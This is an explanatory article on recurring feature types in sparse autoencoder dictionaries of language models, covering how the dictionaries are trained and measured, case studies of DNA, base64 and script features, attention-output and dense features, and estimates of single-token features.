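# Recurring feature types in sparse autoencoder dictionaries of language models

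## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by analyzing its internal workings. Researchers have trained these dictionaries on language models ranging from one-layer models to GPT-4, and certain kinds of feature recur. Many fire on a single word or word fragment. Others fire on a short phrase, on one kind of text such as DNA sequences, or on a common word in only one kind of text. These regularities could come from the language model, the text it processes, or the training of the dictionary itself, and distinguishing these sources requires some knowledge of how the dictionary is trained.

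### Tokens, activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Most models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words become single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, and rarer words are split into several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model at Anthropic whose tokeniser splits " Pattern" into " P" and "attern", and the Arabic letter ث into two tokens. A feature that responds to a single token may therefore represent a whole word, part of a word or half a letter.

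The models here are all transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position alone. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every next token. A dictionary can take any of these vectors as its input. Because the residual stream starts as the token's vector, a dictionary for an early layer has to reconstruct a good deal of information about which token is there.

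A single neuron is a poor unit of study because it can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in Anthropic's small model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that each feature must be active rarely, or interference between the directions cancels the benefit of representing more features.

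Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to unrelated inputs. Their toy example has one on/off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token. The loss is lower when the neuron fires for two contexts than when it fires for one. If it fires for one, the model predicts that context's token correctly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

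### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector that goes in. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, in the version of Bricken and colleagues,

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It compares the activation with one learned vector per feature, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero, which leaves a list $\mathbf{f}$ of feature activations. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's decoder direction (a column of $W_d$) and adds everything up into a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets. Training then lowers the average of

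$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

over a very large number of tokens, about 8 billion activation vectors in Anthropic's case. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, or to what the language model goes on to do with the activation.

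Cunningham and colleagues use the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Anthropic's team uses separate matrices, and found that the encoder vectors of similar features tilt away from one another, which helps prevent one feature from firing on another's inputs. Both groups fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise, the network could reduce the sparsity penalty by shrinking all its feature activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

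The L1 penalty pushes weak features down to zero, but it has a side effect, because it taxes the strength of a feature as well as its presence. If a lone feature ought to have activation 2, the loss $(2-a)^2+\lambda a$ is lowest at $a = 2-\lambda/2$, which is always too small. Three later variants get their sparsity in other ways:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's models, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token.
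- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more than k features and others fewer; after training, a single fixed threshold takes over.
- JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold, below which its activation is zero, and penalises the number of active features rather than their sum. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced this version at Google DeepMind.

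BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary by token, and in one dictionary some tokens had a single active feature while others had more than 80.

### Why a frequent combination tends to earn its own feature

All four methods favour describing an activation with fewer features. A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a dictionary has three decoder directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed perfectly either as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with an L1 penalty of 2.8, or as 2 times the third direction, with a penalty of 2.0, so the penalty favours the single feature. TopK with k = 1 also favours it, because a dictionary with only the first two directions could use only one of them, leaving a squared error of at least 1.44.

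Suppose that the first direction stands for "this token is *the*" and the second for "this text is mathematics". The language model may well represent these as two separate facts, but the dictionary will still do better with a feature for "*the* in mathematics". A single feature pointing along the combination needs less total activation than two separate features, because the length of a positively weighted sum of unit directions that point different ways is always less than the sum of the weights. The combination has to occur often enough to justify using one of a limited number of features, which is part of why larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. The two directions also have to combine in steady proportions. If the activation had been (1.6, 1.2), the best multiple of the third direction would leave a squared error of about 0.31.

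Bricken and colleagues saw this problem in their own results, where one dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. They acknowledge that the L1 penalty may push too far towards such combinations, but they also expect some of them to be real. If a model stored "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add up two sets of next-token scores, and the sum might not predict precisely enough which nouns follow "the" in a physics text. The arithmetic above doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does mean that a combined feature in a dictionary is, by itself, weak evidence that the model has a combined feature.

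### Measures

L0 is the number of features active on a token, normally averaged over many tokens. In the example, it is 2 for the first reconstruction and 1 for the second. A dead feature is one that has stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features were dead when they took no steps to prevent it.

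Two measures describe how good the reconstruction is. Explained variance compares the squared error with that of a constant guess, the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}.$$

Added cross-entropy loss measures how much worse the model's next-token predictions become when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ replaces $\mathbf{x}$ in the running model (cross-entropy is the average negative log probability of the token that actually comes next). It doesn't always track explained variance. In Google DeepMind's GemmaScope collection (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*), dictionaries for the residual stream add more loss than those for MLP and attention outputs at roughly comparable explained variance. This is probably because a single block contributes only a small part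 of the stream, so an error that is large relative to the block's output is small relative to what later layers receive.

Some papers convert the added loss into a "fraction recovered", relative to the loss added by deleting the activation completely. A high fraction can still correspond to a large drop in performance. Gao's largest dictionary, with 16 million features for GPT-4, recovers 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

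The standard measure for comparing features is cosine similarity, $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}/(\|\mathbf{u}\|\|\mathbf{v}\|)$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The direction (0.6, 0.8), which combines (1, 0) and (0, 1), has similarity 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second.

A feature's logit weights describe how much it raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. They are calculated by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix. For the DNA feature in Anthropic's one-layer model, the highest weights are on strings like AGT and GCC. This calculation is close to exact in a one-layer model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same projection for deeper models, where the shared residual stream makes it reasonable, but it leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature.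 Ablation includes those effects by subtracting the feature's contribution, running the rest of the model, and checking which predictions change. Since the training loss contains neither quantity, both are useful checks on whether a feature matters to the model.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input through a sparse set of features. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than the contents of one vector.

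### The types of feature

A single-token feature fires on one vocabulary item and its close variants in any context. Anthropic's smaller dictionaries have one for " P" at the start of a word. An n-gram feature fires on a particular run of n tokens. The standard example is a trigram feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". A context feature fires on most tokens of one kind of text, such as DNA sequences or base64 strings (an encoding of binary data as letters and digits). A token-in-context feature fires on a particular token in a particular kind of text. For example, one fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the scores of words such as "denominator".

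The boundaries between feature types are less firm than their names suggest. The mathematical "the" feature also fires, more weakly, on "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows. In Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that looks like a plain apostrophe detector, but separate features cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Whether a feature counts as single-token can therefore depend on whether anyone checked the occurrences of the token where it doesn't fire.

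A motif is any type or arrangement of features that recurs within one dictionary or across several. To measure recurrence across dictionaries, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds. They count a feature as reappearing in another run if some decoder direction in that run has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. At the 0.7 threshold, the combined direction from the worked example would match (0, 1) but not (1, 0).

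### The dictionaries

Much of the evidence comes from five sets of dictionaries. Bricken's team labels its runs A/0 to A/5 in order of size, where the letter stands for the language model, so A/1/2937 is feature 2937 of run A/1. Res-jb is Joseph Bloom's public release for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. LlamaScope is a set of 256 dictionaries that He, Shu and colleagues trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Base and described in *Llama Scope* (2024).

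| Dictionaries | Language model | Site | Features per dictionary | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer runs | One-layer transformer, 512 MLP neurons | MLP neurons | 512 (A/0), 4,096 (A/1), 16,384 (A/2), up to 131,072 (A/5) | L1 |
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-70M, residual stream of 512 dimensions | Mainly the residual stream | A chosen multiple of 512, such as 1,024 | L1 |
| res-jb | GPT-2 Small, residual stream of 768 dimensions | Residual stream, every layer | 24,576 | L1 |
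| GemmaScope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, three layers | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs (27B: residual stream only) | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU |
| LlamaScope | Llama-3.1-8B-Base | Every layer and sublayer | About 32,000 or 128,000 | Modified TopK |

GemmaScope also includes one suite of transcoders, for the 2B model. Its successor, GemmaScope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). GPT-2 Small has several other sets of autoencoders besides res-jb, including Gao's and Bussmann's at layer 8 and Gerasimov's at layer 7, and results from one set may not hold for another. The rows of the table differ in site, size, sparsity method and language model, so if a feature type is common in A/1 but scarce in res-jb, any of these differences might be the cause.

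## Case studies of individual features

The sparsity penalty alone can produce tidy-looking features, so researchers try to establish what a single feature responds to and how it affects the model's predictions. The most detailed examples come from Bricken and colleagues' October 2023 study of a one-layer model. They examined four features from run A/1, one each for DNA sequences, base64 strings, Arabic script and Hebrew script. They made five claims about each feature: it fires almost only in its own context (specificity), it usually fires when that context is present (sensitivity), it changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context, no single neuron does the same, and a second model trained from another random seed has a similar feature.

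### Testing the DNA feature against a proxy

To measure specificity and sensitivity over millions of tokens, the team needed a way to label text as DNA without looking at the model. They used a proxy, a score that a short program can compute from the text alone. For a string $s$,

$$\text{score}(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{DNA})}{P(s)} .$$

The numerator is the probability of producing the string by drawing letters at random from A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Any other character gets a probability of $10^{-10}$. The denominator is the product of the overall frequencies of the string's tokens in the dataset. A positive score means that the string is more likely as random DNA letters than as ordinary text. Since earlier tokens can affect a feature's activation, the team scores stretches of various lengths ending at the current token and keeps the highest score. Each stretch has at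 least two tokens, because a single token such as CAT also occurs outside DNA.

Suppose the tokens TGG and AGT each make up one in a million tokens of the dataset. The string TGGAGT has probability $(1/4)^6$, about $2.4\times10^{-4}$, as DNA and $10^{-12}$ as ordinary text, so its score (with natural logarithms) is about 19. If there is a space between the two triplets, and the token with the space is equally rare, the numerator shrinks by a factor of $10^{10}$ and the score drops to about −3.7, so the proxy rejects a string that is plainly DNA.

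The DNA scores fall into two well-separated groups, so the team reduced them to a yes-or-no proxy. This proxy has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with the activations of the DNA feature, A/1/2937 (1 would be a perfect linear match). The team then read examples where the two disagreed. They sampled text at several activation levels, because a feature whose strongest examples all fit one concept can still respond to unrelated text at lower activations. All ten random examples above an activation of 6.0 were DNA. At lower activations, the proxy often classified the text as not DNA, but in all but two of the disagreements they checked, the text was DNA in a format that the proxy doesn't allow, such as "TGG AGT". The feature also fires on the characters '- in "5'-TCT", which aren't DNA but come just before some. It mostly misses DNA at the start of a sequence, where it may not fire on the first few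 tokens, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. The 0.8 correlation therefore probably understates how well the feature tracks DNA.

The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, gives the clearest numbers on specificity. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, though three out of four of the faintest activations are on something else. These faint activations matter less than stronger ones because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. When each activation is weighted by its size, most of the total falls on Arabic text.

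### Why the base64 proxy reaches only 0.38

The base64 feature, A/1/2357, seems about as specific as the others judging by its examples, but its correlation with its proxy is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of this shortfall to the proxy, which assigns a probability of 1/64 to each of the 64 permitted characters, including every unaccented letter and every digit. Long English words still score badly, because any particular string of eleven letters has a probability of about $10^{-20}$. But a short, rare mix of letters and digits scores well even if it isn't base64. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, score well because they are so unlike average text, though the dictionary has a different feature for them, A/1/3817.

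An over-broad proxy can greatly lower a feature's measured correlation with it. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and fires on a fraction $q$ of the tokens that the proxy flags and on no others. If both are rare, their correlation is about $\sqrt{q}$, so a feature that fired on one in seven of the flagged tokens would score 0.38 despite having no false alarms. The real feature has graded activations and some false alarms, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a low correlation doesn't have to mean a messy feature. Some of the gap does come from the feature itself, which skips single digits inside base64 strings because another feature handles them.

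The Hebrew feature is in between, at 0.55. It also has a helper feature, A/1/1016, which fires on the first byte of most Hebrew letters and predicts the byte that completes the letter.

### Effects on the output, and the search for a matching neuron

The proxy concerns only when a feature fires, while the feature's logit weights show its effect on the output. The DNA feature's weights favour more DNA. Most of the Arabic feature's weights are near zero, with a small separate group for tokens that help to write Arabic. For the base64 feature, the two groups overlap. The token "fr", for example, has a moderate weight, which makes sense because it can be part of a base64 string but is also a common abbreviation for French.

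Logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations, or the feature may be active only where other features have already made the same tokens very unlikely. Calculating the weights also involves replacing the model's final normalisation step with a linear approximation. The team therefore ablated features, and also held them at a high value while the model wrote text. The results of both experiments were consistent with the weights.

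*Towards Monosemanticity* lastly checks whether each feature simply duplicates a single neuron. It compares the feature with the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's over about 40 million tokens. It also tries the neuron with the largest coefficient in the feature's direction, but reports that this method is less reliable, perhaps because neurons operate on different scales. For the DNA feature, the two methods pick different neurons, and neither responds mainly to DNA.

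| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Most correlated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| DNA (A/1/2937) | 0.8 | Neuron 67; DNA is a tiny share of what activates it |
| Arabic script (A/1/3450) | 0.74 | Neuron 489; a mixture of non-English languages |
| Hebrew script (A/1/416) | 0.55 | Neuron 489 again |
| Base64 (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | Neuron 470; base64, code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses |

Neuron 489 is the best match for both Arabic and Hebrew script, which fits the superposition account. The two scripts rarely appear together, so a model can store both in overlapping sets of neurons without much interference.

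These four features are strong evidence that such features exist, but the researchers say they chose them from 4,096 for ease of analysis. A program can recognise a string of A, T, C and G, but there is no equally simple test for text about fantasy games, the researchers' own example of a feature they couldn't study this way. The selection probably makes the dictionary look better than it is, since a context with its own alphabet is also easy for a small model to represent cleanly. Assessing the typical feature requires drawing features at random and judging them, as the same team did with blinded ratings.

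### The recurring types in the one-layer model

Browsing the dictionaries more widely, Bricken and colleagues found context features like the four above and far more token-in-context features, such as A/0/341 for "the" in mathematical text and A/0/20 for "<" in HTML. They had expected some token-in-context features, but not so many. In hindsight they thought this was natural for an MLP layer, which is well suited to detecting combinations of conditions, such as a particular token in a particular kind of text.

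The trigram features surprised the team for a different reason. Attention alone could predict the "19" in "COVID-19" by attending from the hyphen back to "COVID", but the model also has an MLP feature for it, A/2/12310. Single-token features seemed even stranger, because every transformer has a direct path from the current token to the next-token scores and can use it to learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without any neurons. The team at first classed these features as a bug, but came to think that each one stands in for many narrower features that a small dictionary can't represent separately.

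In the larger dictionaries, such as A/4, some features respond to much longer sequences. A series of them covers part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in the licence headers of many open-source programs. *Towards Monosemanticity* interprets the series as a form of memorisation, because each feature is nearly binary and responds to a very specific situation. It is surprising that a model with 512 neurons has room for this. Features this narrow also reveal a lot about the training text. A/1/3949 fires mainly on "pone", short for the journal PLOS One, in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and is active on 0.02% of all tokens. The paper concludes that at least one token in 10,000 of the Pile, the public training dataset, is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal in a citation.

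Another group of features exists only because the tokeniser splits many non-Latin characters into two tokens. For the Tamil letter ண, the first token roughly identifies the script and the second identifies the letter. Some features fire on first halves and predict second halves, while others fire on second halves and predict the first half of the next character. Chinese is more complicated because common characters have their own tokens. One feature fires on both whole characters and second halves, since the same tokens can follow either, and another fires only on first halves.

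### Chains of features

The two Tamil features form a loop in which each one predicts tokens that make the other fire. Bricken and colleagues compare such chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. The smallest chain has one member, the base64 feature, which raises the scores of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" and fires again if one of them comes next. A two-member chain produces variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with A/0/207 firing on the words in capitals and A/0/358 on the underscores between them. A four-member chain produces simple HTML, such as `<div>` followed by a line break, two tabs and `<span>`. Another produces internet chat, such as a nickname in angle brackets followed by "lol ubuntu ;)".

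The features in these chains are linked through the text, so the chains are not circuits, meaning parts of a model that training has fitted together. The model was trained to predict one token at a time, and the chain loops back because programmers alternate capitals and underscores. The authors suggest that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output could develop chains whose features adapted to one another, but this model had no such training.

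The examples are also simple partly because the dictionary is small. Those above for variable names, HTML and chat all come from A/0, the smallest run. In larger dictionaries, each feature splits into several. Even in A/0, the HTML chain is incomplete because its features don't describe what happens after the model writes "href", which opens a link and leads to more complicated text.

### Features as predictions

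The chains work only because each feature has an output as well as an input. Bricken and colleagues point out that one can label any feature in their model by the text that activates it or by the tokens it makes more likely. For base64 the two labels are nearly the same, because more base64 usually follows. For A/0/341 the labels differ. The feature's weaker activations on "special" and "this" are mistakes if the label is "the word *the* in mathematics", but they make sense if it is "a mathematical noun phrase is coming". The DNA feature's response to "5'-" also makes sense as a prediction of what follows. The larger dictionaries also have features for Australia, Canada and Africa, each of which predicts names of places in that region when the grammar allows a place name.

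The argument for reading a feature as a prediction is particularly strong in a one-layer model. No layers follow the MLP, so a feature can affect the output only by raising or lowering next-token scores. The argument is weaker for early layers of a deeper model, because later layers can use a feature for something other than predicting the next token.

On the predictive reading, two features that fire on different inputs but favour the same next tokens should also have similar directions, because they need to produce similar changes in the output. The authors suspect that this explains why features cluster. For example, features for full stops in different kinds of text all favour a space and a capital letter next.

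### The same types in other small models

Several of these types turned up in other work from 2023. Logan Riggs Smith trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and found a feature in one MLP layer for "$" in LaTeX equations. In the residual stream of the same model, he found mostly single-token features, along with detectors for German and for title case. Bricken and colleagues found close counterparts of both detectors in A/0. Cunningham's team, also working on Pythia-70M, found apostrophe features that each respond to different contractions. Anthropic had already seen base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals neurons in earlier one-layer models, whose activation function encourages each neuron to respond to one thing. Those neurons were found without a dictionary, so dictionary training can't fully explain these three types.

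Neel Nanda's October 2023 replication, summarized alongside the original paper, used a different one-layer model with GELU activations instead of ReLU. He found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable, including one for title case and one for "and I". He also extended the neuron check from a handful of features to the whole dictionary. A single neuron explained 4% of the features well, between two and ten neurons explained another 4%, and the other 92% were spread over many neurons.

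More than half the features in Nanda's dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Anthropic's team had also seen a cluster of very rare features, at much lower frequencies, and thought it was an artefact of dictionary training. Nanda found the same direction when he trained with other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it came from the language model. But when he forced a dictionary to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one, which is hard to explain if the model has a single special direction. He couldn't interpret the original direction, and it remained unclear whether the cluster came from the model or from dictionary training.

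Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* described dictionaries for the MLP activations of an eight-layer model. The last layer's features looked much like those of the one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on single tokens, and predicted plausible next tokens. This fits the argument about predictions, since the last MLP of a deep model is in the same position as the only MLP of a shallow one. Features in earlier layers were more abstract. Some responded to causes of death, body language or descriptions of conflict, and the team had the impression that layers 4 to 6 contained the most high-level features.

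Token-in-context features were still common. Each of the five examples from layers 2 and 3 responds to a single token, such as "As" in violent or emotional scenes. In layer 5, one feature fires on the comma between an "if" clause and its consequence. However, Anthropic was looking for features relevant to safety and didn't count feature types carefully, so these examples don't measure how common emotional contexts are or how features differ across layers.

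### Attention outputs and the "board" feature

MLP and residual-stream dictionaries dominate this early work. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained theirs on the output of attention layers in a two-layer GELU model, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. An attention layer consists of several heads, and the authors lay their outputs end to end, so that each feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ splits into one slice per head. The share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is

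$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j\|\mathbf{d}_{i,j}\|}.$$

Three families of features appeared in all the models studied. The first is induction features, which depend on repetition. One such feature in the two-layer model fires on any token that came before "board" earlier in the text, and raises the score of "board". For example, if a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature fires on the second "black". Sorting features by the token that activates them would miss this pattern, because that token varies while the predicted token stays the same.

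The case study follows Anthropic's method of comparing a feature's activations with a proxy for the pattern it is thought to detect. The proxy matched the feature's stronger activations well. In a million tokens, the pattern occurred 68 times without activating the feature. Manual review of all 68 cases found that "board" was clearly not the right continuation, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token. The feature also activated weakly where the proxy found no pattern, for which there are several possible explanations. The proxy misses inexact repetitions. The dictionary has only about 16,000 features for a model with some 50,000 vocabulary tokens, so features it lacks may show up as mixtures of those it has. Superposition itself should also cause some interference.

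On random token sequences repeated twice, the feature fired only where "board" was due next, so it isn't a general detector of repetition. Another test used a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature fired only when a chalk board had been mentioned earlier in the sentence. A full description of the feature therefore needs both the repetition that triggers it and the token it makes more likely.

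Kissane and colleagues then looked for a family of similar features. A single head supplies nearly all of the "board" feature's activation, so they collected the 586 features in which that head's share was at least 0.6. For each, they took the token it favours most and sampled 200 texts containing that token. A feature passed if, in more than 60% of cases, it was inactive before the token's first appearance and active before later ones, as an induction feature should be. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features with little connection to the head. The family makes up about 5% of the live features in the dictionary. They call the method crude and expect errors in both directions, but unlike a single case study, it estimates how common a feature type is.

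The second family, local context features, are active over short stretches of text with a clear end. One fires after "Which" at the start of a question and raises the score of the question mark. At least three heads contribute to it, so studying any one head would only partly explain it. High-level context features, the third family, stay active through most of a text. One such feature, for text about pets, raises the scores of "dog" and "canine" and draws on earlier pet-related words. It is the same kind of context feature found in the one-layer study, but here the source of its information is also visible.

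GPT-2 Small has other feature families that the researchers didn't find in the two-layer model. Some of its features fire on repeated tokens, predict the next item in a sequence (17 after 16), repeat a name from earlier in the text, or lower the score of a token that has already appeared. One in layer 9 predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". The researchers were surprised to find it in an attention layer, because recognising "a number, then *and a*" requires combining several facts, which they would expect an MLP to do. Anthropic was surprised by the opposite case with "COVID-19", where an MLP did work that attention could have done alone. The two examples suggest that an n-gram feature's location isn't a reliable guide to which part of the model would be expected to compute it.

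The authors also read the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Single-token and bigram features were prominent in layers 0 to 3, layers 4 to 9 had more abstract features, and the last layer returned mainly to grammar and bigram completions. This progression is much like the one in Anthropic's eight-layer model, though it again rests on people reading examples. When the authors rated 30 random live features per layer, they could interpret 60% of those in layer 8, but because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%.

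### Features that are active much of the time

Most of the features described so far are rarely active. Dictionaries also tend to have some dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers had wondered whether these were failures of the sparsity penalty. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by a dictionary's dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new dictionary on what was left, which had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations. The result held for dictionaries of two sizes.

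The form of dense features depends partly on the dictionary. Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The same pairing appears in a dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B with automatic tests. Position features, for example, track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. They found these by correlating the strength of a feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the first token, over 5,000 texts. Sentence and paragraph features are prominent before layer 10, while whole-input features occur throughout the model. It makes sense for position features to be dense, because every token has a position.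 In the early layers, many other dense features separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.

First-letter features appear late in the model. A feature counts as one if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises most, or of the 100 it lowers most, begin with the same character. In layer 25, 114 features meet this test, and 21 of them are dense, about a fifth of that layer's dense features. They relate to the first letter of the next token, not the current one. One of these features, for R, is active on 16% of tokens. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so the feature must often be active when the next token begins with something else. Other features are narrower and active much less often, such as one for tokens that begin with "br".

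The methods of the earlier case studies work poorly on two other groups of features. The first consists of features in the last layers that lie largely in directions the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so their logit weights fall on obscure tokens and explain little. Removing certain of these directions changed the model's overall confidence in its predictions. Freezing the final normalisation step mostly eliminated this effect, which suggests that the model uses the directions to adjust its confidence.

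The other group, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from text to text. One opposite pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The model's activations were pushed towards one member or the other, and a second language model compared the resulting text with passages that had activated each member. The second model found 4% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same article, and 71% when they came from other articles. A proxy written for one article would fail on the next, because the method assumes that a feature has a fixed meaning. These results don't rule out that the pair represents some general property too abstract for anyone to have named.

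They explain less than half of the dense features they found, even with all these groups. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features, and that others combine two real quantities, because dense features are active together so often that a dictionary gains little from separating them.

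## Counting the features that respond to single tokens and short phrases

Estimating how many features in a dictionary respond to single tokens or short phrases requires a rule that a program can apply to each one. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features in the res-jb dictionaries reconstruct common unigrams and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) find only 364 single-token features across all twelve layers, about one in 800. Both groups studied the same dictionaries, so the difference must come from their rules.

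### Feeding the model one token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm test features without running text. For each item in the vocabulary, they give GPT-2 Small the beginning-of-sequence marker followed by that item, and record which features fire on the item. They keep the marker because the model's attention relies on it, and removing it disrupts the model in strange ways. For longer n-grams, they put two or more tokens after the marker and record the features that fire on the last one.

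In layer 8, 76% of the features fire for at least one unigram. To test whether this predicts when they fire in ordinary text, the paper compares the unigrams that activate each feature with the tokens on which it fires in longer prompts. The top unigram matched for 39% of these features, and at least one unigram matched for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. The headline estimate of 35% to 45% falls between the two, but the paper gives no cut-off for "reconstruct", so another researcher could run the same test and get a different number.

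The remaining 24% of layer-8 features respond to no single token. Some of them respond to longer sequences. *Tokenized SAEs* tested the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and a minority of features responded to none of them. These features seemed to have more interesting meanings. The size of this minority is unclear, because the paper gives 24% as the share of features that no unigram activates, while a longer online account by the same authors, with the same title, gives about 24% as the share that no short n-gram activates. The two shares can differ, since a feature for "New York" might not respond to "York" alone.

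The bigram estimate is also easy to misread. A feature that fires on "the" in any context will also fire when the model reads "of the", so many of the same features probably count towards both the 35–45% and the 70%. Finding features that need two tokens requires comparing the response to the pair with the response to its last token alone. Dooms and Wilhelm ran a related test on their own dictionaries. They take the text that activates a feature most strongly and feed the model only its last token, then its last two, and so on. They record how many tokens the feature needs to fire at all, and how many it needs to reach 90% of its maximum. A feature for "recipe" should need one token, and a feature for "York" after "New" should need two. Features in layer 5 started firing after very few tokens, while those in layer 10 often needed more.

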